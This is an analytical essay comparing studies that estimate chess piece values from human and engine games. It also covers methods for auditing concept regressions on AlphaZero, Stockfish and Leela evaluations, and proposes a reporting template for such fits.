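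Ratings are noisy measurements of skill. When Pav predicted results from ratings alone, their weight was 0.853, whereas perfectly calibrated ratings would give 1. He estimated by simulation that the noise in a rating difference has a standard deviation of about 58 points. To correct for it, he added more noise in steps, refitted each time, and extrapolated the trend back to zero noise. The correction raised the weight of the rating difference from 0.80 to 0.94 but hardly changed the piece values. An extra knight improved a player's odds about as much as 196.8 extra rating points before the correction and 195 after it. For a queen, the values were 651.8 and 650. Both fits include ratings, so comparing them shows the effect of correcting the ratings but not the effect of controlling for skill.

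Removing positions with a capture pending had a much larger effect:

| Weight in rating points | All positions | No capture on the next move | No capture on the next two moves by either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 60.1 | 67.6 | 69.5 |
| Knight | 147 | 195 | 199 |
| Bishop | 168 | 214 | 219 |
| Rook | 248 | 311 | 316 |
| Queen | 479 | 650 | 656 |
| Queen, in pawns | 8.0 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Positions | 4,006,957 | 3,008,797 | 2,506,200 |

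The first filter raises the queen's weight by 36% and the pawn's by only 12%. Unfinished exchanges would produce this pattern, as in the earlier example of a queen about to be recaptured. But the filter depends on what a player chose to do next, so a position stays in the sample if the player overlooked a capture. Pav also notes that winning material is a normal step towards winning the game, so the filter may remove some of the effect being measured. He calls the filter crude and recommends a better one.

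The filter in *Finding the value of pieces* checks the move before the position, while Pav's checks the move after it. If White has just taken a knight and Black is about to recapture, both filters remove the position. If a rook has been hanging for several moves and the opponent takes it, the position just before the capture passes only the blog's filter. The position just after the capture passes only Pav's, provided no further capture follows.

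Resampling the games a hundred times gave Pav a confidence interval of 644.7 to 653.1 for the queen's weight. The unfiltered weight of 479 is far below this range. He concludes that confidence intervals are somewhat misleading in a study of this size, since a reasonable change of filter changes the estimates much more than chance does.

### The pawn as a unit

Dividing every weight by the pawn's makes all the piece values depend on how the fit treats pawns. Pav tested this by adding terms for passed pawns, which have no enemy pawns in front of them on their own or neighbouring files. The weight of an ordinary pawn fell from 67.6 to 56.1 rating points, while a passed pawn one step from promotion was worth an extra 140, making it worth about as much as a knight. The queen's weight barely changed, from 650 to 658, but its value in ordinary pawns rose from 9.6 to 11.7.

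The fitted piece values also depend on the stage of the game. Bååth (2015), in *Big Data and Chess Follow-up*, took a million positions from 100,000 human games in a database of about 2.2 million, and divided them into stages of ten moves. The fit left out draws. During the first ten moves, the weights were close to zero, and losing a rook even slightly raised the predicted chance of winning, which Bååth suggests a few rook sacrifices could explain. The weights grew as the game went on, and between moves 50 and 60 they almost reached the textbook values of 3 for a knight, 3 for a bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The fit to all stages together had valued the queen at only about four pawns.

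Marijn Schouten, a reader of the blog, argued that the fit overvalued pawns because it treated them all alike, although some later become queens. Pav's fit with passed pawns supports this argument, since it lowers the value of the ordinary pawn.

Pav also found that the weights grow during the game, but his piece values in pawns fall. Between the 10th and 19th ply, a queen was worth 379 rating points and a pawn 22.9, a ratio of 16.6. Between the 90th and 99th, a queen was worth 778 and a pawn 91.9, a ratio of 8.5. Analyses of human games therefore disagree on whether a queen is worth more or fewer pawns early in the game than later. One likely reason is that Pav removed pending captures, while Bååth describes no such filter. Half-finished exchanges are probably more common on a crowded board, and they would lower the early weights in Bååth's fit. Measured in knights, Pav's queen value changes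 much less, from 3.9 to 3.0.

Pav's figures for Chess 960, where the pieces start on shuffled squares, are 2.7 pawns for a knight, 3.0 for a bishop, 4.2 for a rook and 8.7 for a queen. The figures for standard games are 2.9, 3.2, 4.6 and 9.6. The Chess 960 games run from 2013 to 2025, so the two sets of games differ in players and period as well as in starting positions.

### Removing pieces instead of waiting for imbalances

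In games, an extra piece usually comes with other differences in the position. A player may have given up a safe king for it, or may have won it by outplaying the opponent. Two of the studies avoid this by removing pieces from positions directly.

Pav ran Stockfish 17.1 against itself from the normal starting position with one or more pieces missing. It played at four strength settings, nominally from 1600 to 2800, with a search depth of 7. A logistic regression on 461,000 games, with terms for the strength settings, gave 2.7 pawns for a knight, 2.9 for a bishop, 3.6 for a rook and 4.9 for a queen. Measured in rating points, pieces were worth more than in human openings. A knight was worth 250 points, compared with 97 in the Lichess positions from plies 10 to 19, and a pawn was worth 93, compared with 23.

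The low queen value surprised Pav, and he doesn't explain it. He suggests that the gap in rating points could come from pending exchanges in the Lichess data, some other bias in how imbalances arise in human games, or Stockfish's greater skill at using an advantage.

Errors by the weakened engines may explain the queen's low fitted value, though this is an inference. On the rating scale, the knight's 250 points correspond to an expected score of 0.81, and the queen's 460 points to 0.93. If a queen were worth 3.1 knights, as in the AlphaZero fit, its expected score would be about 0.99. The side with the extra queen can't score that high if it still loses or draws a few games through blunders. The fit restricted to engines with equal settings gave nearly the same queen-to-knight ratio, so mismatched opponents aren't the reason.

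In the other study, Tang and colleagues derived piece values from Stockfish 17 using positions from 7,656 classical games played in 2023 between players rated above 2500. For each human position, Stockfish also evaluated more than twenty edited versions, most of which would not occur in a grandmaster game.

Their main aim was to predict a piece's value without running the engine twice. A simple predictor uses the piece's type, colour and square, and a larger one also uses a compressed description of the whole board. They trained and tested both on the classical games, and separately on 6,925 Magnus Carlsen games ranging from one-minute online games to classical ones.

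| Collection | Positions | Error of simple predictor (cp) | Error with the whole board (cp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsen's games | 549,410 | 83.2 | 72.7 |
| Classical grandmaster games | 533,540 | 78.0 | 65.5 |

The errors are mean absolute errors on games kept out of training, although 6% to 8% of the test positions also appeared in training because games share openings. Tang and colleagues suggest that classical games have more consistent structures, which makes the values easier to learn. The values could also vary less in classical games, since the simple predictor does better on them without seeing any structure. Training a predictor on one collection and testing it on the other would help to decide between these explanations, but each of the four figures comes from training and testing on the same collection. The team warns that accuracy may drop in other kinds of games without retraining.

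### The values side by side

The next table puts the results together, with the queen's value in knights added because it doesn't depend on the treatment of pawns.

| Study and positions | Target | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | Queen in knights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues, AlphaZero self-play | game result | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 | 3.1 |
| *Finding the value of pieces*, Fairy-Stockfish games | game result | 3.16 | 3.28 | 4.93 | 9.82 | 3.1 |
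| Pav, Lichess games, all positions | game result | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| Pav, Lichess games, no capture next | game result | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| Bååth, human games, moves 50–60 | game result | almost 3 | almost 3 | almost 5 | almost 9 | about 3 |
| McGrath and colleagues, human games | AlphaZero's value | close to 3 | close to 3 | close to 5 | close to 9 | about 3 |
| Pav, Stockfish games with pieces removed | game result | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
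| Tang and colleagues, grandmaster games with pieces removed | change in Stockfish's evaluation | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 | 1.6 |

The values in the table differ more clearly by method than by whether the games came from humans or engines. The queen is worth about three knights in the regressions on imbalances that arose in play, whether the players were people, AlphaZero or Fairy-Stockfish. It is worth less than two in both studies that removed pieces, although one used engine games and the other human games. Both of those studies relied on a recent Stockfish, which could also explain the lower value.

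The other choices differ from row to row as well:

| Study | Curve and loss | Positions or games left out | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | tanh, squared error | none described | AlphaZero, one second per move |
| *Finding the value of pieces* | logistic regression | positions after a capture or promotion | Fairy-Stockfish, far above human level |
| Pav, Lichess games | logistic regression with ratings | positions before a capture, in the filtered fits | people rated 1200 or more |
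| Bååth | logistic regression | drawn games | strong people, median rating about 2400 |
| McGrath and colleagues | tanh, absolute error | positions with equal piece counts | people, from the ChessBase archive |
| Pav, pieces removed | logistic regression with strength settings | none described | Stockfish 17.1 at reduced strength |
| Tang and colleagues | no curve, median change | removals that make the position illegal | grandmasters |

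Comparing AlphaZero's queen value of 9.5 pawns with Pav's values from human games does not show whether the source of the games matters. Pav's fit gives 9.6 with a capture filter and 8.0 without one. The filtered value is close to AlphaZero's, but Tomašev and colleagues describe no capture filter, so the unfiltered value, which is 1.5 pawns lower than AlphaZero's, is arguably the fairer match. The two fits also use different losses and different players, and the effects of these differences could cancel or add up.

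AlphaZero's rook value of 5.63 and Fairy-Stockfish's of 4.93 both come from engine games, yet they differ by 0.70. Fairy-Stockfish's value is only 0.33 away from Pav's, which comes from filtered human games. If the source of the games were the main cause of these differences, the two engine values should be closer to each other than Fairy-Stockfish's is to Pav's.

Two published queen values for atomic chess, a variant in which every capture also destroys the pieces around it, don't show how much engine and human play differ. *Finding the value of pieces* puts the queen at 5.57 pawns in engine games, and Pav puts it at about 10 in human games. But Pav's fit has separate terms for passed pawns, which lower the value of the ordinary pawn and so raise every value measured in pawns. Some of the gap may still reflect a real difference between engine and human play.

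Tang and colleagues' comparison with AlphaZero has a similar weakness. Tomašev and colleagues fitted the AlphaZero values to the final results of games, but Tang and colleagues describe them as the effect of piece counts on AlphaZero's predicted outcomes. The gap between 9.5 and 5.14 for a queen therefore reflects differences in the target, the engine and the definition of a piece's value.

Some comparisons within a single study are much better controlled. Pav's filtered and unfiltered fits use the same games, curve and rating control, so they can support a claim about the filter. The two collections in the study by Tang and colleagues use the same engine and predictors, so they can support a claim that piece values are easier to predict in classical games than in Carlsen's mixture. Both collections contain human games, so comparing them can't support a claim about self-play.

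### Why AlphaZero's snapshots all faced the same human positions

Of the regressions in the tables, only the AlphaZero one fits a network's value. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* used the same set of human positions for every snapshot of the network, so that changes in the network's style of play couldn't alter the sample.

This is an argument for a fixed set, but not necessarily one from human games. Positions from the final snapshot's games would stay just as constant across the training run. Human positions have the further advantage of being the same for every training run. The preprint compares four runs on the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. After a million steps, two of the networks gave one defence (the knight move to f6) a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and preferred a pawn move to a6. Positions from AlphaZero's own games would therefore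 feature different openings in different runs, and a gap between the runs' fitted weights could come from the openings alone.

AlphaZero's openings also differ from human ones. The preprint measures the variety of first moves in bits, where a higher number means a more even spread. Three of the runs ended between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to about seven or eight equally likely first moves, while top-level human play at the end of the twentieth century had 1.87 bits, equivalent to fewer than four. The AlphaZero figures come from the network's move probabilities before search, which reflect the randomness in its training games, so they aren't exact counts of the positions it would reach.

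A fit on a fixed set of human games doesn't measure the weights on self-play positions. The weight of mobility, measured on human games, might stop rising at some point in training while the network continues to respond more and more strongly to mobility in self-play. The weight could also rise on human positions without rising on self-play positions.

The network's familiarity with a fixed set of positions also changes during training. Because training starts from random games, an early snapshot has trained on almost nothing like a normal human middlegame, while a late one has trained on strong play. The growing weights on king safety and mobility may partly reflect this, because a network could learn to use a concept in its own games before it can apply it to unfamiliar positions. The preprint's evidence can't separate learning a concept from learning to apply it to human positions. An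 analyst with access to Leela's snapshots could fit each one on three fixed sets of positions, taken from human games, an early snapshot's games and the last snapshot's games. If each concept's weight begins to rise at the same training step on all three sets, the order in which the concepts emerge doesn't depend on the source of the positions.

Pav proposes having engines play on from positions that occurred in the Lichess games and comparing their results with the human ones. This would keep the positions the same and change the players. For a value network, the analyst needs to do the opposite and compare one network on two sets of positions. None of the studies in the tables does this, so their piece values can't be used to estimate how much the choice between human and self-play games would change a weight or an R².

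## Reading the residual and reporting the result

When a list of concepts explains 70% of a network's evaluation, some of the other 30% may be the network's own understanding of chess. The rest can come from a badly chosen curve or unit, captures in progress, interactions among the listed concepts, concepts missing from the list, and the network's own mistakes. An analyst can test for each of these, but the order of the tests matters, because an error in the curve can look like an interaction, and an interaction can look like a missing concept.

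### A test for each component

To test the curve, the analyst keeps the fitted weighted sum and replaces the tanh with the rising curve that best fits the network's values. If R² on held-out games rises from 0.70 to 0.75, the shape of the tanh accounted for 5 of the 30 unexplained percentage points. To test the unit, the analyst lists the hundred largest residuals in centipawns and again in expected score. A position that appears only on the centipawn list is probably there because of the unit.

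Captures in progress matter because a trained network's raw value partly anticipates the next move. Probes of AlphaZero's layers could accurately predict whether the opponent could capture a queen or was threatening mate in one. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* interprets this as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead without any search. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* reports that Stockfish's network can also detect certain threats statically. Stockfish 8's terms don't need to detect them, because the engine's search plays out exchanges. The network and the concepts can therefore disagree over something as simple as a queen about to be captured.

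The analyst can split the held-out positions into quiet ones and ones with a capture pending, and compare their mean squared errors. Suppose a quarter of the positions have a capture pending, and their error is 0.12, compared with 0.04 for the quiet ones. The overall error is then 0.06. It would be 0.04 if the positions with a capture pending had the same error as the quiet ones, so pending captures account for up to a third of the residual.

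This test needs a definition of a quiet position. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, require that neither king is in check, that no pawn attacks a piece, and that every attacked pawn or piece has a defender. This definition uses only the board, which is better than relying on what the players did next. But it allows positions where a rook attacks a defended queen, which is common halfway through a queen exchange. Excluding every position where a less valuable piece attacks a more valuable one would fix this.

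Two concepts interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose an attack on the king is worth 0.3 to the attacker when queens are on the board and nothing when they are off. Suppose also that the two cases are equally common and each side is the attacker equally often. A weighted sum with the attack and the presence of queens as separate concepts values the attack at 0.15 in every position and explains half the variance. Adding the product of the two concepts explains all of it.

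The useful interaction terms multiply a difference between the two sides by something that is the same for both players, such as the presence of queens, the total material or bishops of opposite colours. The usual method, multiplying every pair of concept scores, would miss most chess interactions, because most of the scores are differences. For example, the product of the material and mobility differences is positive whether the side to move leads in both or trails in both, so it can't show who stands better.

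A more general check is to fit a flexible model, such as a small neural network or a set of decision trees, to the same concept scores. If the weighted sum with the better curve reaches an R² of 0.75 on held-out games and the flexible model reaches 0.78, interactions explain about 3 percentage points of the variance. Most of the remaining 22 probably depend on something the scores don't contain.

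Analysts look for missing concepts by adding candidates to the value regression. McGrath and colleagues list 116 concepts that they programmed themselves, including forks, pins, control of open files and weak pawns, and most of these could be added directly. The analyst should refit the whole model with each candidate instead of regressing the residual on it. If a candidate correlates at 0.8 with a concept already in the model, that concept's weight already includes much of the candidate's effect, and a regression on the residual recovers only 36% of the candidate's weight. If all 116 candidates were useless, about six would still pass a 5% significance test by chance, so any that pass need checking on new games.

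To find the network's own mistakes, the analyst compares the residual with a deeper engine search, converted to the same unit:

| Position | Predicted from concepts | Network's value | Deep search | Share of the residual that the search confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 95% |
| B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 5% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 50% |

In position A, the network's value reflects something real that the concepts miss. In B, the concepts are nearly right and the network is wrong. A search that uses the same network may repeat its errors, so a different engine is a better check. Its evaluations must first be converted to the network's units. The analyst can test the conversion on positions with small residuals, where the other engine's search should agree with the network on average. In endgames with few pieces, a tablebase gives the true result.

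Strong networks make simple mistakes. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of Leela in a position where White's queen can give checkmate in one move. Without search, the network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The paper attributes this to internal features that exaggerate a defensive problem involving the pawn on g2. This was an error in choosing a move, and the network may still have evaluated the position correctly. A value head could make the same kind of error, which would end up in the residual.

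Any residual that survives these tests may reflect knowledge that no human concept names. Regression can't confirm this, because strong players may know an idea that nobody has programmed. A better test is whether people can learn it. According to Press and Golubev's summary of *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the team looked for features that separate AlphaZero's strong lines from its weak ones. They kept those that another program could learn and that appeared more clearly in AlphaZero's games than in human games. They then tested whether four grandmasters could infer the ideas from example positions.

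### Twelve queens that could be taken

The twelve extreme errors mentioned earlier show how to read a residual, although they come from the probe for Stockfish 8's score, not the value regression. The probe used the activations halfway through the fully trained network. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions above the 99.95th percentile of squared error, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In all 12 where the predicted score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, Black's queen could be taken.

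Their explanation is that Stockfish leaves exchanges to its search, while AlphaZero's network has to evaluate positions in the middle of one. The network's activations therefore contain information about the capture, which the probe's prediction reflects. They note that this was the first combination of concept, layer and snapshot they tried, and that they hadn't tuned the cutoff.

Large residuals can therefore have a simple cause. Someone who had only the scores might have taken these 12 positions as evidence of deep positional insight. Listing the legal captures in each position is enough to explain the residuals, and is the first thing to try with the outliers of any value regression.

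The team doesn't say how often a queen can be taken in positions with small residuals. Suppose it can in 3% of all positions. Finding this in all twelve outliers would then hardly be chance, but the test set would contain about 900 positions where a queen can be taken, and nearly all of them would have ordinary residuals. A queen that can be taken would be typical of the outliers but not enough to produce one.

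Outliers are also too few to account for much of the unexplained share. On the scale from −1 to +1, no squared residual can exceed 4, so 15 positions contribute at most 60. With a mean squared residual of 0.05, the total for 30,000 positions is 1,500, so the outliers make up at most 4% of the total. Reading a random sample of positions with ordinary residuals gives a better idea of what the concepts leave unexplained.

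### Auditing a fit on clear advantages

A regression in Press and Golubev's October 2026 paper shows how the choice of positions can distort weights without necessarily damaging a conclusion. Press and Golubev want to explain in words why an engine prefers one move to another. Language models write short programs, called motifs, that return true or false for a position, for example whether the side to move is ahead in material. Each motif gets a generalisation score for how reliably it separates unseen positions that follow a good move from those that follow worse ones.

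To test whether higher generalisation scores reflect better chess knowledge, they drew many sets of ten motifs. For each set they fitted a linear model to predict Stockfish 18's evaluation in centipawns at depth 12, with one weight per motif and a penalty on large weights. The 200,000 positions came from games between strong players on Lichess. Half had evaluations between +125 and +250 for the side to move, and half between −250 and −125. Each model then scored pairs of continuations from 100 starting positions, where one continuation followed Stockfish's best move and the other followed a worse move. Models whose motif sets had higher generalisation scores more often scored the better continuation higher, with a correlation of 0.66.

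The paper doesn't report the type or strength of the penalty, the fitted weights or R², so a reader can only estimate how the design affected the weights and R². The choice of unit probably had little effect. If the evaluations are spread evenly within each band, 96% of their variance comes from the gap between winning and losing positions. Converting to expected score with Lichess's curve leaves that proportion almost unchanged, so the weights would change in scale but their relative sizes would barely change.

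The choice of positions matters more because it selects positions by their evaluation, which is the fit's target, and this biases the weights, as the earlier pawn example showed. In another invented example, a motif is worth 40 centipawns and occurs in half of all positions, while other factors add variation with a standard deviation of 150 centipawns. Fitting only to positions in the two bands gives the motif a weight of about 57 centipawns. A motif worth 400 centipawns gets about 347.

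The filter also inflates R². The motif "ahead in material" is present in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. If the evaluations were evenly spread, this one motif would explain about a third of the variance, even though it doesn't distinguish an extra pawn from an extra rook.

The weights of similar motifs are unreliable too. All four motif collections that Press and Golubev drew from include some version of a material advantage. If a set contains two versions, the penalty affects how much weight each one gets.

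The claim about better continuations depends only weakly on this. It rests on which of two continuations scores higher, and multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Distorted ratios between the weights can change the order, but only when motifs favour different continuations. With the invented weights, seven small motifs would outweigh one large one by 399 to 347, although their true values are 280 and 400. Every motif set goes through the same fit, so errors of this kind should weaken the correlation more often than create it.

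The test continuations have smaller advantages than the positions used for fitting. The advantage is between about +75 and +175 centipawns after the best move, and between −125 and +50 after a worse move. Refitting on positions with any evaluation and repeating the comparison would show whether the correlation depends on the bands.

A greater concern is that the two measurements may use the same positions. The generalisation score uses 100 starting positions, each with eight unseen positions after the best move and eight after a worse one. The agreement test also uses 100 starting positions with eight unseen pairs each, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they are the same ones. If they are, a motif that is usually true after the best move and false after the worse one gets a high generalisation score, and if its weight is positive, it also raises the agreement almost automatically.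 The correlation would then be weak evidence of general chess knowledge, and testing the claim would require new starting positions.

The paper's main result is that choosing motifs from a collection built in advance gave all eight language models a higher average generalisation score than asking them for motifs directly. This comparison uses only the motifs' true-or-false answers, not the linear model, although the same winning and losing positions determined which motifs entered the collections.

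### A reporting template

A published fit should include enough information for a reader to run checks like these. The table lists the details to report, filled in for AlphaZero's value regression.

| Entry | What to state | AlphaZero's value regression |
|---|---|---|
| Target | network or engine, exact version, raw output or search | raw output of the value head, for snapshots up to 1,000,000 training steps; the network is not public |
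| Unit | scale, point of view, any conversion and its constants | value from −1 to +1 for the side to move, no conversion |
| Curve | formula that links the concepts to the target | tanh of a weighted sum plus a constant |
| Loss | loss, any penalty, effect of a second loss | absolute error, no penalty; squared error gave lower piece weights, but no figures |
| Concepts | definitions, software version, scaling | five differences in piece counts, or six Stockfish 8 terms divided by their standard deviations, which are missing |
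| Position source | who played the games, and when | 100,000 random games from the ChessBase archive |
| Filters and split | duplicates, pending captures, positions per game, fitting and test sets | no duplicate FEN strings; only unequal piece counts in the piece-value fit; 100,000 positions for fitting and 30,000 for testing |
| R² on held-out games | in two units, with the mean squared error | cannot be filled: no R² in any unit, and no split by game |
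| Correlation matrix | all concepts and the target | cannot be filled |
| Unique and Shapley shares | with the shared part and any groups | cannot be filled |
| Error bars by game | from resampling whole games | cannot be filled: the published intervals compare three training runs |
| Second position set | the same fit on another source, tested both ways | cannot be filled: human games only |
| Residual tests | each test and the change in error | cannot be filled: the outlier study concerns a probe |

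Outsiders can approximate the correlations among the six terms without the network. Filling in the correlations with the value and the other five blank entries requires the network's values for individual positions, which the team hasn't published. The blanks don't affect the order in which the terms gain weight, which is based on a fixed set of positions.

The entry for the loss is among the easiest to complete. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson fitted their model to Stockfish with both losses. Squared error gave slightly lower piece values, but both sets were close to the usual ones, and the comparison between the network and the hand-written evaluation gave the same result. Reporting this takes two sentences and shows readers that the conclusion doesn't depend on the loss.

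An analyst using a self-taught network can complete the whole table with Leela, whose networks anyone can download. The first row then needs the name of the network file as well as the engine's version, because one version can run many networks.
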